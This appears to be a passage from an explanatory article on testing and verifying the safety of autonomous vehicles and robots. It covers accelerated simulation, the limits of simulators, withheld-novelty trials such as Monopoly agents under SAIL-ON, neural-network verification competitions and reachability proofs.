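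On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed an average of 91,000 tests to reach the chosen precision, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual traffic. There the method needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while the ordinary method would have needed more than 20 million on each.

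In a fuller assessment, several of the same researchers tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in a simulated copy of a test town in Michigan (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The assessment had two tests. The first resembles a driving test, and the system passed 6 of 14 skills. When a pedestrian or cyclist crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of cases. The second used accelerated traffic and gave an estimate of about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Both tests covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a 30 mph speed limit.

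The tests also showed that the software could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, a fault that its developers then fixed. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator used for these tests, calls such discoveries "unknown unsafe events". The name is partly justified, because a search in a simulator with both police officers and lorries could find a combination nobody had thought of, such as a lorry hiding an officer who has just told the car to stop.

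### What the simulator leaves out

A search can combine only conditions that the simulator can represent. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes a search program that learned to set dense fog, which disabled a car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. The program could find this failure because the simulator had a fog setting. No search would have found the flooded road that a Waymo car drove into if the simulator had no standing water.

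Feng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their work mainly covered road geometry and moving objects, which are two of the six layers in one standard model of a driving scene. The other layers include weather, traffic rules and temporary changes such as roadworks.

The limit also affects the importance-sampling estimate, which is unbiased only if *q* is above zero for every real condition that can cause a crash. For a condition that the simulator cannot produce, *q* is zero. Suppose such a condition arises on one drive in 100,000 and causes a crash half the time. The true rate rises from the earlier example's two crashes per million drives to seven, but the estimate stays at two. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

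*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous, without needing probabilities. This removes one source of error, but the space still includes only the dimensions that people chose for it. CrashSim, from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), uses records of real crashes to guide its simulated ones. This should make them more realistic, although the records can't include kinds of crash that haven't happened yet.

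*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, reports that failures found in simulators and other substitutes for the target system often do not occur in the real world. Its method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to learn which substitute results to trust. In driving, robot-arm and walking tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. This makes testing more efficient, but it does not show how many real failures do not occur in the simulator.

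Liu and colleagues found 2.93 crashes per million miles in their simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This is good evidence that their virtual human drivers crash at a realistic rate, but it does not show that Autoware's cameras and software would behave on a real street as they did in the simulator. The team's trials with real cars were meant only to show that the method is feasible.

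### Surprises chosen by outsiders

In a fairer experiment, an independent team chooses whole classes of hazard and withholds them from the developers. The developers hand over a finished controller, and the team compares its performance before and after each hazard appears. The hazards are then unforeseen by the developers, though not by the team. CARNOVEL did not meet this standard, because the researchers chose its roads themselves.

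DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme of this kind called SAIL-ON. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that the programme focused on novelty that violates a stated or unstated assumption in a system's model of the world. The programme's levels of novelty ranged from new objects to new rules, goals and events.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a set of trials that used Monopoly. The evaluators drew surprises from a library of about 45 to 50 and kept the program that generated them secret. Each software player also had to signal when it was confident that something had changed.

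*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's results for one player. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluator introduced a surprise during one of the games and kept it for the rest. The table shows some of the classes of surprise.

| Surprise | Player's detection score | Player's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
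|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

With hard class surprises, the player won 28.9% of its games, little more than the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. A competitor that normally won less often did better here, so ordinary performance was a poor guide to which software would cope. The player's win rate averaged about 70% over all nine kinds of surprise, a seemingly modest drop from 76.5% that obscures its collapse in this one kind. Other surprises were harmless or even helpful. The player detected few of the hard representation surprises but won slightly more often than usual.

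A program that loses a game of Monopoly can start another, but a car has to recover within seconds on its first attempt. Published trials of this design for physical machines are hard to find. They would cost more than trials in games, because someone has to build each hazard safely on a test track or in a laboratory. Each hazard is also only useful until developers learn of it, since they can then train for it. Even if 50 withheld hazards were a fair sample, recovering from all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true recovery rate is at least about 94%.

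### What a proof about a network covers

A proof about a neural network shows that every input in one stated set produces an output in another stated set. A small example is a network that determines how much a taxiing aircraft should slow down. The input *x* is the aircraft's position relative to the centre line, from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right). One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum, in metres per second. The output must never exceed 1.5 m/s.

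A quick check looks at the units separately. Each can reach 1, so the output is at most 2, which does not settle the question. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives 0, so the output is at most 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0, so the output is again at most 1.

Together, the cases cover every position, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. But the proof does not show what happens 1.2 metres from the line, or whether slowing by 1 m/s would prevent an accident.

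Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so the best solvers compute bounds for large groups of inputs and split a group only when its bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are problems that the field considers worth attempting, so the 94% success rate does not apply to networks in general.

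The competition's largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the difficulty of verifying a network depends at least as much on the set of inputs as on its size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom, recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 mm |
| Cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of two to six variables |
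| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a simplified drone | 275 | Ring-shaped regions in a space of six variables |

For large neural networks that process camera images, a proof typically covers small changes to one image at a time, far smaller than the changes caused by rain or nightfall. One image classifier in the competition labelled 85% of its test images correctly. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 2/255 of its range, or less than 1%, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct for only 60% of the images, and it ran out of time on 14%.

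A result also depends on the solver being correct. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require solvers to produce a proof with each result that a property holds. Other software could then check that proof, so engineers would not have to trust the solver.

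### From one decision to the whole machine

A proof about the network alone covers a single decision. Reachability analysis covers a whole manoeuvre by tracking the network and the machine together. Suppose a robot starts within 0.2 metres of its planned path. At each step its controller halves the distance to the path, and a push then moves the robot by up to 0.1 metres either way. After the correction the robot is within 0.1 metres of the path, and after the push it is within 0.2 metres again, so it stays within 0.2 metres for as long as these conditions hold.

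For a real machine, the exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute. Solvers instead use a simpler shape that contains it, and the extra space in this shape can grow from step to step. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a solver that computes bounds on the network and the equations of motion together. They tested it on 12 standard problems, in eight of which the system actually meets its requirement. CLIPPER proved this for six of the eight, more than any of the five other tools did.

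One tool verified an adaptive cruise control in half a second and a navigation task in 14 minutes. No tool could verify a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. The six successful proofs cover only 20 to 50 time steps and approximate continuous motion as a series of jumps.

Before a solver can start, engineers must specify the starting states, the equations of motion, the largest disturbance and the states that the machine must avoid. An unforeseen condition can make any of these wrong. If the pushes on the robot reach 0.15 metres, it can drift up to 0.3 metres from its path. If the floor is slippery and each correction removes only a quarter of the distance, the original pushes can carry it up to 0.4 metres away. If somebody has dug a trench across the path, the robot can meet the requirement and still fall in, because the trench was not listed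 among the states to avoid.

Cameras make proof harder, because nobody has an equation for how every possible scene turns into pixels. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for a taxiing aircraft in which a second network replaces the camera. This network generates images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the network can produce within those ranges, but it does not cover a flooded taxiway if the network cannot produce one.

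### When a bound is enough

Supporters of proof can fairly reply that a bound can be set without identifying causes. The robot's limit of 0.1 metres covers a gust, a passer-by's elbow, a bump in the floor and causes nobody has thought of. No amount of testing with named hazards gives the same assurance.

This is enough when the surprise acts only through a quantity in the model and engineers have a good reason for the limit. The best reasons are physical. For example, a motor cannot deliver more than its maximum torque, whatever the software commands. A limit on wind, however, usually comes from weather records, and an unprecedented storm could exceed it.

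Baheri and colleagues plan to give a drone's monitor stored tables of how far the drone could move within about 5 to 20 seconds, given limits on its motion and on the wind. They exclude collisions with an aircraft that nobody can control or predict. A useful limit on that aircraft's motion is much harder to justify, and one loose enough to cover almost anything it might do could leave the drone unable to do its job.

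Stated limits also help outside testers choose their tests before the robot enters service. They can look for anything that pushes it too far, weakens its corrections or makes its planned path dangerous, rather than for surprises in general.
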